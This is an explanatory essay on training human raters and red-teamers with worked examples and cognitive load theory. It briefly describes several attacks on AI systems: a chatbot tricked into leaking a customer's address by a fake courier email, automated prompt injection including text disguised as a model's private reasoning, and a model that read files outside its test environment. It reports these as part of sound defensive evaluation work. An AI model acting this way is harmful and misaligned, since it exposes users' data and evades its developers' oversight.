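# Training human raters and red-teamers: worked examples, fading guidance and cognitive load

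## What raters and red-teamers do, and how their work is scored

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what the models write. Raters compare or grade the models' answers. Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly so that its developer can find and fix the fault. Both groups usually go through onboarding, with instruction, practice and a test, before their work counts. Educational psychologists have spent decades studying questions relevant to the design of such training, mostly with school and university students. They have asked whether novices learn more from a solved problem with its steps laid out (a worked example) than from solving problems unaided, how soon a teacher should withdraw help (fading), and what the small capacity of working memory implies for both (cognitive load theory). How much of this research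 applies to AI evaluation depends on what the work involves and what counts as doing it well.

### The three jobs

In preference labeling, a rater chooses the best of two or more responses. Suppose a user asks how many days February will have in the year 2100. Response A correctly gives 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Response B gives 29, because 2100 is divisible by 4, and sets out the leap-year rule in a friendly numbered list. A rater who remembers only the divide-by-four rule will pick B and probably feel quite sure.

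In output grading, a rater scores a single response against a rubric, a written standard for what earns each score. Suppose a model has to summarise a landlord's notice, and the rubric gives one point for the date by which the tenant must leave, one for the landlord's reason, and one for adding nothing that isn't in the notice. A summary that gets the date and reason right but adds a cleaning fee the notice doesn't mention earns two points out of three.

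In red-teaming, the developer names a harm, such as a shop's chatbot revealing a customer's home address, and the red-teamer looks for a way to cause it. In this example, the chatbot refuses a direct request but reveals the address when the red-teamer pastes in a fake email from a courier who needs it for a redelivery. The red-teamer saves the transcript and reports it.

The choice between A and B becomes training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores each response, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common formula for the probability that people prefer A to B, exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A rater who picks the 29-day answer therefore pushes its score up and the correct answer's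 score down. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives the rater sees.

Developers mostly use grades as evaluation scores to compare models, but grades can also be used in training. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, treats rubric items as separate rewards with adjustable weights. Red-team reports lead to fixes. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the document about testing that a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI describes reproducing each reported jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards), mitigating it and testing again. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked, and drew some of its evaluation requests from human red-teaming.

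### What AI judges have taken over

AI models now do much of this judging. According to Lambert, the split between AI and people differs by task. In evaluation, AI judges do the scoring cheaply, while people still build the benchmarks and set the reference labels, the judgements that count as correct. The split is less clear for preference data. Academic studies find that AI preferences perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the newest models is unknown. People still do more or less all three jobs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, describes workers on data platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

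People still do some rating tasks because AI judges get them wrong. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether assistants know when to apply a user's stored preferences, used human labels because AI labels were inconsistent when the answer depended on context. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges and people had substantially different preferences among long answers with citations, and that superficial features such as length could sway the AI judges. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes that people write the criteria and AI apply them at scale. It warns against having AI propose each decision for a person to approve, since people under time pressure tend to go along with the AI.

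Automation has gone furthest in red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, chiefly by prompt injection (planting instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read). When GPT-Red and human red-teamers attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. OpenAI still plans to continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside it. The attacker's goal was specified in advance in these scenarios, so the comparison doesn't show who is better at noticing a harm that nobody had specified.

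AI judges don't make rater training obsolete, and may make it more important, because developers check the judges against human labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a judge's high agreement with people means nothing if the people's labels were invalid. The judge will then repeat the fault at scale, so a rater's misreading of a rubric can affect more scores than it used to.

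Onboarding is usually modest. *MENLO* (2025), which graded how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, had its expert raters read written guidelines, attend live walkthroughs and take practice tests whose answers the project's authors had set in advance. Anyone who scored below 80% had to retrain. Raters from an outside vendor also got a video and quizzes. Such tests do screen some people out. *SafeTutors* (2026) recruited 33 crowd workers, of whom 24 passed its ten-item test.

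### Accuracy, agreement and chance

A test with known answers measures accuracy, which is how often a rater's judgement matches the reference label. A ten-question test measures it only roughly. If each question has two possible answers and the pass mark is eight, someone who guesses at random passes about 5% of the time, and a rater whose true accuracy is 80% fails about a third of the time.

Reference labels are expensive, so projects often measure how often raters agree with one another instead, whether or not they are right. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one label is common. If two raters each mark 5% of responses as harmful at random, they still agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance,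 given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If those two raters agreed on 92% of items, their kappa would be about 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, and is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with more than two raters, with missing labels, and with scales on which a one-point difference should count for less than a four-point one.

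A kappa means little without some idea of what good human raters achieve on the same task. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared an AI judge with the majority vote of human annotators and got a kappa of 0.48, up from 0.40 before the researchers added one sentence telling the judge to be conservative. The 0.48 is less poor than it looks, because expert annotators reached only 0.724 with each other. A newer model reached 0.591.

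Agreement and kappa measure how consistent raters are with each other, not how accurate they are. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.8² = 64% of items. Both are wrong on 0.2² = 4%, where they also agree because there is only one wrong answer. They therefore agree 68% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.36 if each answer is correct equally often. Two raters who are each right only 20% of the time would also agree 68% of the time.

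Two raters who know only the divide-by-four rule for leap years would agree on whether February has 29 days in 2100, 2101, 2104, 2200 and 2300. Their kappa would be 1, but they would both be wrong about 2100, 2200 and 2300. Kappa's correction for chance doesn't lower their score, because their agreement comes from a shared misconception.

Pooling labels has the same problem. A majority vote of three independent raters, each right 80% of the time, is right 89.6% of the time. If the three make all the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that researchers on an early Anthropic project did not select workers by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller set with more checking. That can work when raters make different mistakes, but pooling won't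 correct the answer to the February question if most of them have forgotten the rule about 400.

All this assumes that a correct answer exists. Liu and colleagues stress that preference labeling typically has no true label, since two careful people may legitimately want different things from a response. *BenchPreS*, for example, had three people label each item and kept only the items on which all three agreed, which gives cleaner labels but discards the borderline cases. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it makes the data less useful for teaching, because new raters most need to see how an expert decides borderline cases.

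### Skill and attention

Raters also go wrong because they are not really looking. Liu and colleagues model this simply. A rater attends to each item with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. In their version p is the share of the population that would prefer a given response. Where a reference label exists, p can instead stand for the chance that an attentive rater gets the item right, and the chance of a correct label is then

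ηp + (1 − η)/2.

Two imaginary raters, Ana and Ben, are both 70% accurate, but for different reasons. Ana reads everything (η = 1) but has a shaky grasp of the guidelines (p = 0.7). Ben knows the guidelines well (p = 0.9) but reads only half the items (η = 0.5), so his accuracy is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A good course could raise Ana's accuracy to 90%, but it would not help Ben, who already knows what it teaches.

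The formula also applies to a rater who has both problems. Improving p raises accuracy in proportion to η, so a course that lifts skill from 0.7 to 0.9 adds ten percentage points to a half-attentive rater's accuracy and twenty to Ana's. Improving η raises accuracy in proportion to p − ½, so attention makes no difference for a rater who would only be guessing anyway. On the February question, p may well be below one half for a rater who knows half the rule, in which case that rater would do better to flip the coin.

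Whether training can fix inattention depends on its cause. Better training might help if Ben loses focus because forty pages of guidelines overwhelm him, but it probably won't if he is tired or earns the same whether he reads or not. Liu and colleagues treat η as something the rater chooses in response to pay, and much of their analysis concerns bonus schemes rather than instruction.

An accuracy score cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) applies the same formula to ordinary chatbot users and gives a more extreme example, in which full attention with an underlying rate of 0.6 produces the same pattern of labels as attention to one item in five with a rate of 1.0. One remedy is to show some items twice. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a rater repeats the earlier label with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for an attentive rater sometimes changing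 their mind. If δ is 0.1, Ana repeats her label 95% of the time and Ben repeats his 72.5% of the time.

The check works on Ana only if she applies the same mistaken rule each time. A novice who reads carefully but has no settled rule will answer inconsistently, which raises δ and makes her look like Ben. Someone has to review her reasons, or how long she spent, before deciding whether she needs a lesson or a break.

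Spot checks by an expert are the usual alternative, but on close calls they reveal little about a rater's attention. If 60% of people would prefer one response, and the rater and the expert each choose it with 60% probability, they agree only 52% of the time even when both pay full attention. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an inspector would need roughly 100 to 500 items per rater to distinguish acceptable from poor attention, even under optimistic assumptions. Items with clear answers are far more informative, which is a reason to use them in onboarding even if the real work is full of close calls.

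### Scoring red-teamers

Nobody knows how many faults a model has, so nobody can say what share of them a red-teamer found. Agreement between raters gives a little reassurance about their labels, but it is no use for scoring red-teamers, because two who file the same attack have duplicated each other's work.

A red-teamer's score has to reflect the variety and severity of the faults they find, as well as the number. Suppose one red-teamer files forty reports, all using the courier email with a different company's name on it, and another files three: the courier email, a trick with the order-history page, and a request that makes the chatbot print the whole customer table. Scoring by number alone would put the first far ahead, but the developer learns much more from the second, whose reports expose three separate weaknesses, one of them serious.

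Variety matters because developers can fix whole classes of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found that text disguised as the model's own private reasoning could fool GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI reports that such attacks now work on GPT-5.6 less than 10% of the time. Severity also matters, because developers use it to set priorities. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. When the underlying model exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

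Success rates also depend heavily on the target. GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, so a person who spends a week on that model and finds nothing may still be very good at the job. Comparing red-teamers fairly requires giving them the same target, the same time and the same definition of the harm. Someone also has to judge whether each report shows that harm and how severe it is, which is a form of output grading and has the same problems of accuracy and agreement.

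### The problem of systematic error

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, is about how to design evaluation to minimise systematic human error, which enters a model's training signal through limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots. Two assumptions on the page are that outputs have a quality that is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately, and that the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters. The first assumption holds for the February question, but arguably not for a lot of preference labeling, in which raters choose between two tones of voice.

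AISI lists eight sub-questions. Should developers give more weight to labels from confident raters, or pool labels from many raters? Does it help if raters discuss an item before labelling it, or have more time, given that slower work produces less training data? Can non-experts judge an AI's answer from surface signs such as tone, as they sometimes can with human experts? Would it help to let raters question the model, or to have one copy of the model attack another copy's argument? Would it help to give raters weaker AI assistants, which they may ignore or follow uncritically?

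Several of these would do little for our leap-year raters. They are confident, so weighting answers by confidence makes things worse, and pooling fails for the reason already given. Discussion might work if one of them knows the rule about 400. Teaching them the rule would also work, but the eight include little about instruction. The only question about learning is whether people can learn to judge how much time to spend on a choice.

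## The theory of cognitive load and what it predicts for learning to judge

Cognitive load theory is an account of why some ways of teaching work better than others. The psychologist John Sweller developed it in the 1980s, partly from experiments on how students learn algebra. It starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Psychologists once put its capacity at about seven items, but *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* (Ngu and Phan, 2022) cites more recent research that puts it at about four. People also lose almost all new information after about twenty seconds unless they deliberately rehearse it, according to *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* (Kuldas, Satyen and colleagues, 2014).

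These limits apply only to new information. People store what they already know in long-term memory as schemas, patterns that tie many details together, and a whole schema takes up only one place in working memory. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, give the example of the written word "characteristics". A fluent reader takes it in as one thing, while someone still learning the alphabet has to keep track of many separate marks. Sweller and his colleagues think expertise generally works this way, and that the main job of teaching is to build schemas.

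How hard something is to learn depends on its element interactivity, the number of things a learner must consider together because they affect each other. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and falls only if the teacher changes what there is to learn or the learner comes to know more. Extraneous load comes from how the teacher presents the material and what the exercise makes the learner do, so better design can reduce it.

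### A novice with two answers and a guideline

Suppose Ana, the careful rater with a shaky grasp of the guidelines, joins a new project. A user with only vinegar and bleach in the house asks how to get mould off a bathroom ceiling. Answer A is a long, tidy, numbered list. Step 2 is to soak the mould in vinegar, and step 6 is to spray bleach on whatever is left. Answer B is just as long, rambles, and leaves out opening a window, but it includes the instruction to pick one product and never combine the two. Ana has to compare the answers on clarity, completeness, accuracy, fit to the request, and safety. She has a 20-page guideline open in another window. Page 6 defines a major fault, and page 15 has the rule that a major safety fault outweighs everything else.

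B is the better answer, because vinegar and bleach together give off chlorine gas. By the time Ana reaches safety, her fifth criterion, she needs to keep in mind:

- what the user wants and has in the house
- the definition of a major fault
- step 6 of answer A, and step 2, which makes it dangerous
- the matching passage in answer B
- her verdicts on the other four criteria
- the rule for weighing the criteria

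That makes ten items, counting each passage and each verdict as one. This is a rough count because what Ana can treat as one item depends on what she knows. A chemist would see "vinegar, then bleach" as a single familiar hazard.

Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) explains why working through such a task unaided may teach her little. People who have no schema for a problem tend to use means-ends analysis, repeatedly looking for a move that narrows the gap between where they are and where they want to be. This can solve the problem, but it takes up capacity they need to form a schema. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) add that novices who are busy searching cannot attend to the stages they have passed through and the moves that went with them. Ana might flip between the windows for ten minutes and correctly choose B because its warning is in capital letters, without learning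 anything about vinegar, bleach or page 15.

An algebra student who can't find the next step is stuck, but a rater like Ana can always click on A or B. Ngu and Phan describe research in which experts sorted physics problems by the principle involved, such as conservation of energy, while novices sorted them by surface features, such as whether the picture showed a slope. A novice rater could likewise choose the response with a numbered list without searching much, so her working memory would not be overloaded. An example might still help her by showing her where to look, rather than by reducing the load on her working memory as the theory predicts.

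### How a worked judgement helps

A worked judgement is a worked example for raters. It shows the two answers, the verdict, and the reasoning that leads to it. For the mould question, it would show steps 2 and 6 of answer A side by side, with an explanation that combining them releases chlorine, that this is a major fault, and that under the rule such a fault outweighs A's tidy layout. Ana no longer has to search the guideline or remember her earlier verdicts, since they are on the page. She still has to understand how the two steps combine, which is intrinsic to the task. If she had never heard of the danger, she would also learn about it from the example, which she would not do by practising with the guideline.

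Another way to reduce the load is to practise one criterion at a time. Ana might check ten pairs of answers for safety alone, until she knows what a major fault is without looking it up, and only later weigh safety against clarity. Sweller and colleagues describe an experiment by Pollock and others (2002) in which some learners studied the separate elements of complex material first and then the whole, with all its connections. They learned more than learners who studied the whole twice. But practice on single criteria cannot teach raters the rule on page 15, which is about how criteria combine. Sweller and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on practising parts of a complex task.

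The second window causes what the theory calls split attention. Ana can't tell which answer is better from the definition on page 6 alone, and she can't classify the fault in answer A without it, so she has to keep one in mind while she reads the other. The remedy is to place the definition next to the passage. Researchers first described the effect in geometry lessons that separated the diagram from the steps of the proof.

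Redundancy looks similar but calls for the opposite remedy. In a 1991 experiment by Chandler and Sweller, people who studied a diagram of blood flowing through the heart and lungs learned more than people who studied the same diagram with text describing the flow. Sweller and colleagues explain that it takes effort to find out that two sources contain the same information. If Ana's screen shows the definition of a major fault, a pop-up that paraphrases it and a video clip that repeats it, the designer should delete two of them. Whether a source is redundant also depends on the rater's experience. A definition beside the item helps Ana in her first week but may only get in her way in her tenth.

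### What the theory predicts for raters

The main prediction is that novice raters will learn more if they study worked judgements before they practise alone. As they build schemas, the examples should help less and eventually hinder learning, so guidance should shrink over time. Later sections cover the experiments on both points, which are mostly about school and university subjects.

The theory also bears on when raters should read the 20 pages. Sweller and colleagues distinguish background that a learner needs to reason about a task from how-to rules that apply the same way every time. They advise teaching the background before the task, because studying it while working would cause overload, and giving the rules at the moment of use. Raters would therefore learn why safety outranks clarity in a lesson beforehand, and see the instructions for flagging a major fault beside the item. Handing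 them the whole guideline and leaving it open while they work follows neither recommendation.

Worked examples should lose their advantage when the elements of a task hardly interact. Sweller and colleagues cite experiments in which students learned to solve mathematics problems better from examples, but learned definitions better by producing them than by reading them. If that carries over to rater training, a designer should quiz raters on what "major fault" means and use worked judgements to teach the comparison itself.

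The variety of the examples matters too. In a 1994 geometry experiment that Sweller and colleagues recount, Paas and van Merriënboer predicted that varied problems would help students who studied worked examples, because they had spare mental capacity, and harm students who needed all of theirs to solve problems unaided. They found this interaction. For raters, this suggests starting with varied worked judgements and adding variety to unaided practice more slowly.

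Sweller and colleagues doubt that anyone can teach general thinking skills, because people pick these up without instruction and there is little evidence that courses in them improve performance across unrelated subjects. The theory therefore predicts that a course in "critical thinking" would help raters less than a list of household chemicals that nobody should mix. Sweller and colleagues do accept that telling learners which kind of problem calls for a skill they already have can help. The same may be true of AISI's question about whether people can learn to judge how much time to spend on a choice. Ana could perhaps learn to slow down when an answer contains a sequence of steps, even if nobody can teach her good timing in general.

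For red-teamers, the closest prediction comes from experiments that removed the goal from a problem. Students who were asked to calculate as many values as they could, rather than a particular one, didn't have to work out how to reach a target and could attend to what each step did. Similarly, a trainee might learn more from an afternoon of finding out how a shop's chatbot reacts to different requests than from trying to extract a particular address. This is a guess based on physics exercises, which may not carry over fully because real red-teaming has a goal.

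### Measuring load

Researchers usually measure cognitive load by asking people about it. On the most common scale, which Paas introduced in 1992, people give a single rating of the mental effort they invested, with nine possible answers. Sweller and colleagues defend the scale by citing comparisons in which it was as valid and reliable as physiological measures, and they consider it more sensitive to small differences. However, researchers use it inconsistently. Some ask about difficulty instead of effort, although a rater who finds a task hopeless may put in very little effort. Some ask only once, at the end, which gives a higher figure than the average of ratings taken after each task.

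A single figure also mixes intrinsic and extraneous load, and the theory's advice depends on telling them apart. If Ana reports a high load, the designer can't tell from the figure whether to give her easier items or move the definitions. Longer questionnaires are meant to measure the two loads separately. *Example-based learning in heuristic domains*, a study of worked examples in argumentation, used one with statements such as "This task was very complex" and "it was exhausting to find the important information". Ana may not be able to rate these two statements separately, since she has never seen the task laid out well. *Toward Mental Effort Measurement Using Electrodermal Activity Features* notes the criticism that people may be unable to distinguish the kinds of load in their own reports. Sweller and colleagues call the results for one ten-item questionnaire promising but want more evidence.

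The questionnaires also don't agree closely. *Comparison of the effect of 360° versus two-dimensional virtual reality video*, a trial with medical students, reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the questionnaire it used and older ones, including Paas's scale. Squared, those correlations mean that the instruments share only about 16% to 38% of their variance. Physical measures have problems too. For example, a learner can tap a rhythm with one foot while studying, so that mistakes in the rhythm reveal a high load, but the tapping adds to the load.

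Another older questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which asks about mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. It cannot measure extraneous load separately, according to *User interface design in mobile learning applications*. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) used it with paid annotators, who labelled the emotions in online comments from a list of either 11 or 30 emotions, with 29 people in each group. Those with the long list reported higher mental demand and took 25 seconds per comment, compared with 18 for the short list. Reported effort and frustration did not differ significantly. But those with the short list felt restricted by it on 33.5% of comments, compared with 11.6% for the long list, and were less confident in their labels.

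The short list made the task lighter, but it also removed distinctions that people wanted to make. For a third group, GPT-4 removed the unlikely emotions from the long list for each comment. This group took about 17 seconds and felt restricted on 13.9% of comments. In the theory's terms, the filter seems to have removed mostly extraneous load, though Niu and colleagues also found that it dropped about 10% of the labels that people with the full list chose. They measured load during labeling and did not test whether anyone learned to label better.

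### Can any result count against the theory?

In 1998 Sweller and colleagues counted a third kind of load, germane load, which came from the effort of learning itself. They assumed that when better presentation reduced extraneous load, germane load took its place. The total should then have stayed the same, but many studies found that it fell. In 2011 Sweller and others therefore redefined germane load as the working memory that a learner devotes to intrinsic load, and no longer added it separately to the total. *Cultivating Reasoning Through Example-Based Or Self-explanation-based Teaching (CREST)*, a 2026 study of medical teaching, still scores germane load separately, with four of its ten questions.

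Critics object that this third category, germane load, lets the theory explain any result after the fact. Suppose trainee raters who must write a reason for each verdict report a higher load than trainees who don't. A researcher can call the extra load germane if they go on to judge better, or extraneous if they judge worse. Without a separate measure of each kind of load, nothing could show that the explanation was wrong. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experiments behind the theory did not try to measure load, and that researchers took the expected learning results as support for the theory.

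But the change to germane load was itself a response to data that did not fit. After a 2018 study suggested that sustained effort depletes working memory capacity, Sweller and colleagues also gave up the assumption that a person's capacity is constant. More importantly, the theory predicts in advance which teaching will work, as in the geometry experiment on variety, and these predictions can fail.

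The objection seems right about explanations in terms of cognitive load, but it is much weaker against the theory's advice. If novice raters learned as much from unaided practice as from worked judgements, that would count against the theory. Its defenders could still reply that the raters weren't really novices or that the criteria didn't really interact, so anyone who runs such a trial should settle both points before seeing the results.

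Critics also say the theory neglects motivation. Kuldas and colleagues argue that a design that frees up working memory doesn't by itself get people to use it. This matters for paid raters, because a rater who knows the guidelines but reads only half the items would have working memory to spare and not be using it.

### Does working memory capacity decide who benefits?

People differ in how much they can hold in working memory. If examples help by reducing the load on it, people with less capacity should benefit most. Sana and Fenesi (2025) argue in *Working Memory and Instructional Fit* that they do, but concede that few studies have tested such interactions directly.

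The direct tests are less encouraging. Schwaighofer, Bühner and Fischer (2016) taught students statistics with problems that had no set solution procedure, and found that the benefit of worked examples did not depend on working memory capacity. Students with lower shifting ability, meaning they were slower to switch between tasks, did benefit more. FORRT's *Executive functions as moderators of the worked example effect*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2020 replication with a mixed outcome. It found the same result for shifting ability and again no sign that working memory capacity mattered.

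Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, reanalysed the data from that repeat. The 115 students had solved six statistics problems, 57 with worked examples and 58 without, and explained their reasoning in writing. The researchers scored how well each student used facts from the case to justify a statistical claim, which is close to what Ana does when she cites steps 2 and 6. Worked examples improved learning partly by improving these explanations, and this indirect benefit was larger for students with lower working memory capacity. The same analysis of the 2016 data had found no such indirect benefit, so only one of two similar datasets supports the result.

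Bichler and colleagues list three possible reasons why the earlier tests found nothing. Learners may find ways to reduce the load on their memory, and the students in the replication had pencil and paper. Worked examples may not make up for low working memory capacity. Or the problems may have been so demanding that they overloaded even students with high capacity. If the third reason were correct, the results would not count against the theory, but someone would need to show the overload independently. The first is plausible for raters, who can scroll back, take notes and usually set their own pace.

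This gives little reason to test new raters' working memory before deciding who gets examples. What they already know about the task is a better guide. The ability to shift attention may matter more than the theory suggests, since raters spend much of the day switching between two long answers and a guideline.

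## Laboratory and classroom experiments on worked examples

The research on worked examples grew out of a number puzzle. In the early 1980s Sweller and two research students asked undergraduates to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. The only way to solve any of the puzzles was to alternate the moves. Sweller (2016), in *Story of a Research Program*, recalls that the students rarely failed to reach the target, but very few noticed the pattern. If someone had told them to alternate, they could have solved every such puzzle, however long. Sweller began to suspect that school exercises had the same weakness, and that teachers should show students how to solve problems instead of making them search.

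### The algebra experiments

*The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) reports five experiments. A typical task was to solve a + b = c for a. In one experiment, more experienced students remembered equations better than beginners and were better at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. In the other four, some students studied equations with the solution written out line by line, while others solved equations themselves, and then everyone took a test. In experiments like these, students in the example group usually alternate between studying a solved problem and solving one, as the Learning Scientists explain in *Worked Examples*.

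Studying the examples took much less time than solving the problems, and students who studied them later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. In the fifth experiment, according to Matuschak's reading notes on the paper, they needed about half as long on the test and made a fifth as many errors. But the benefit disappeared when the test problems differed even modestly in structure from the ones they had studied. If rater training works the same way, a worked judgement about vinegar and bleach might help Ana with an answer that mixes bleach and ammonia, but not with one that recommends two medicines that interact.

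Sweller's group then tried geometry and physics, and found no benefit. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, describe one of these experiments, in which Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) used six pairs of problems about circles. One group received the first problem of each pair already solved, and the other had to solve both. The example group did no better on any measure, and the group that had solved everything was faster on the test. Tarmizi and Sweller blamed split attention, because students had to match each line of the solution to a separate diagram. They tested this explanation in two more experiments and found that studying examples worked better than practice when the solution steps were explained on the diagram itself.

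A worked judgement that sends Ana off to page 15 for the rule could fail in the same way.

### The size of the effect

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, screened 8,033 abstracts and combined 181 results from 55 studies. The average effect was g = 0.48, where g is the difference in average score between students who learned from examples and those who didn't, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores are normally distributed, the average student who learned from examples did better than about 68% of those who didn't. Examples had a medium-sized effect both when they introduced a new skill and when they served as practice. Most of the studies were about algebra and geometry in middle and high schools, according to Learning and the Brain's *Using "Worked Examples" in Mathematics Instruction*.

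Some of the studies behind the average are weak. In June 2026 the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates education research, reviewed one of them, a randomised trial of worked examples in algebra with 81 eighth-graders. So many students had dropped out that the reviewers accepted the trial only "with reservations".

The comparison group also matters, and critics argued that examples only look good beside unaided problem solving. *The worked-example effect* (Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues, 2009) therefore compared two versions of a computer tutor that supports students as they solve problems, one of which also gave them examples. In the first experiment, students with the examples acquired about the same procedural skill in less time. *Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2015) reports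 a similar result from a classroom experiment. Students learned equally well from worked examples, examples with mistakes, tutored problems and ordinary problems, but the worked examples took far less time.

A project that already gives trainees practice items with good feedback should therefore not expect a gain of 0.48. It might still train equally accurate raters in less time, which would save money if it pays trainees by the hour.

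### Asking learners to explain the examples

In the 1980s, researchers noticed that students who learned a lot from examples explained the steps to themselves more often and more accurately than students who learned little. So they added self-explanation prompts, which ask the learner why a step is right. But Barbieri and colleagues found that examples with prompts had a smaller effect than examples without them.

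One explanation from Barbieri and colleagues, according to Learning and the Brain, is that the students' explanations were often poor and drew on misconceptions they already had. If Ana thinks vinegar is harmless because people eat it, a prompt to explain why answer A is unsafe could lead her to rehearse that belief. Another possibility is that the studies with prompts differed from the rest in other ways, such as harder material or weaker students. Random assignment does not rule this out, because Barbieri and colleagues were comparing separate studies.

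Other evidence is more favorable to self-explanation prompts, but only slightly for worked examples. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, breaks down the results of a 2018 meta-analysis by task. Prompts improved learning with an effect size of 0.79 when students read a text and 0.48 when they solved problems. With worked examples, the effect size was 0.36 and not statistically significant. Perhaps a good example already contains most of what a prompt would get the learner to work out.

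Prompts seem to work better when they help the learner answer. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, another meta-analysis, found larger immediate effects when teachers trained students to explain or gave their answers a structure. For Ana, that might mean choosing the decisive criterion from a list and then writing a sentence about it, instead of answering an open-ended "Why?"

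### Subjects without a fixed procedure

Anyone who follows the rules for solving a + b = c will get the right answer, but there is no such procedure for comparing two answers about mould. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, calls material ill-structured when learners have only rules of thumb, which help but don't guarantee a correct solution. Researchers have successfully used examples to teach several such skills that are much closer to grading than algebra is, including analysing legal cases, writing essays about English literature, recognising designers' styles and assessing how students study.

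Examples in such subjects have two layers of content, and the learner has to follow both. In one set of lessons on argument, high-school students watched two people debate whether to resettle the lynx in a German forest. Renkl calls argument the learning domain, because the lesson is meant to teach it, and the lynx the exemplifying domain. In the mould question, the learning domain is how to weigh a safety fault against clarity and completeness, and the exemplifying domain is household chemistry. A trainee who remembers only that mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine has not learned how to judge the next item, which may be on another topic.

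The example therefore has to explain both the chemistry and the general check, which is whether separate steps become dangerous in combination. It should also use a subject the trainees can easily follow. Renkl cites two studies in which learners who knew little about an example's subject also learned little of what the example was meant to teach. If a project needs a difficult subject, he suggests teaching its basics beforehand. He also warns against very heated topics, such as compulsory Covid vaccination, because learners may get caught up in the issue itself. Projects that grade political answers will eventually have to use such topics, but probably not in the first lesson.

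Questions can also draw attention to an example's subject matter instead of the skill it is meant to teach. In lessons on mathematical proof, students learned less about how to construct a proof when they had to fill in missing geometry. Prompts about climate change similarly interfered with learning to argue about it. So "Which fault decides this comparison, and under which rule?" is a better question for a trainee rater than "Which gas do these products give off?"

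The lessons on proof also included prompts that worked. Students picked from a list which stage of the argument they had just read, then briefly justified their choice in writing. Renkl recommends starting with multiple-choice prompts like these and moving to open questions later. The evidence for multiple-choice prompts alone is thin, since the 2018 meta-analysis had only two results for them, with an average effect of 0.24, so adding the written justification is probably wise.

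Worked examples may not need expensive materials. Students in a 2019 experiment learned argumentation equally well from videos, written dialogues and graphic novels, and needed less time with the written and drawn versions. A project like *MENLO*, which gave some of its raters a video, might do as well with text.

The closest parallel to grading comes from teacher education. Student teachers watched staged videos of tutors teaching the circulatory system, pressed a button whenever something important happened, and afterwards interpreted some of those moments using concepts from an introductory text. Beginners at this task tend to call what they see "good" or "bad" without giving a reason, much as a new rater might. The student teachers did best when the researchers cut the videos into segments of three to four minutes and gave them a diagram of the concepts to choose from. But their performance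 did not carry over to new videos without those aids. Renkl thinks the single training session was probably too short. Tests of trainee raters should still leave out any menus and highlighting used in training, because the real work won't have them.

### Do examples work by improving explanations?

The 2026 analysis by Bichler and colleagues, whose working-memory results appear in the previous section, is one of the few direct tests of why examples help in an ill-structured subject. They had randomly assigned the 115 students to see six problems either with or without worked solutions. Each problem described a fictional researcher's question, mixing relevant and irrelevant facts, and asked how to answer it statistically. The solutions had three steps: identify the variables and the design, choose an analysis, and state its assumptions. Colours and arrows linked the facts of the case to the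 statistical concepts.

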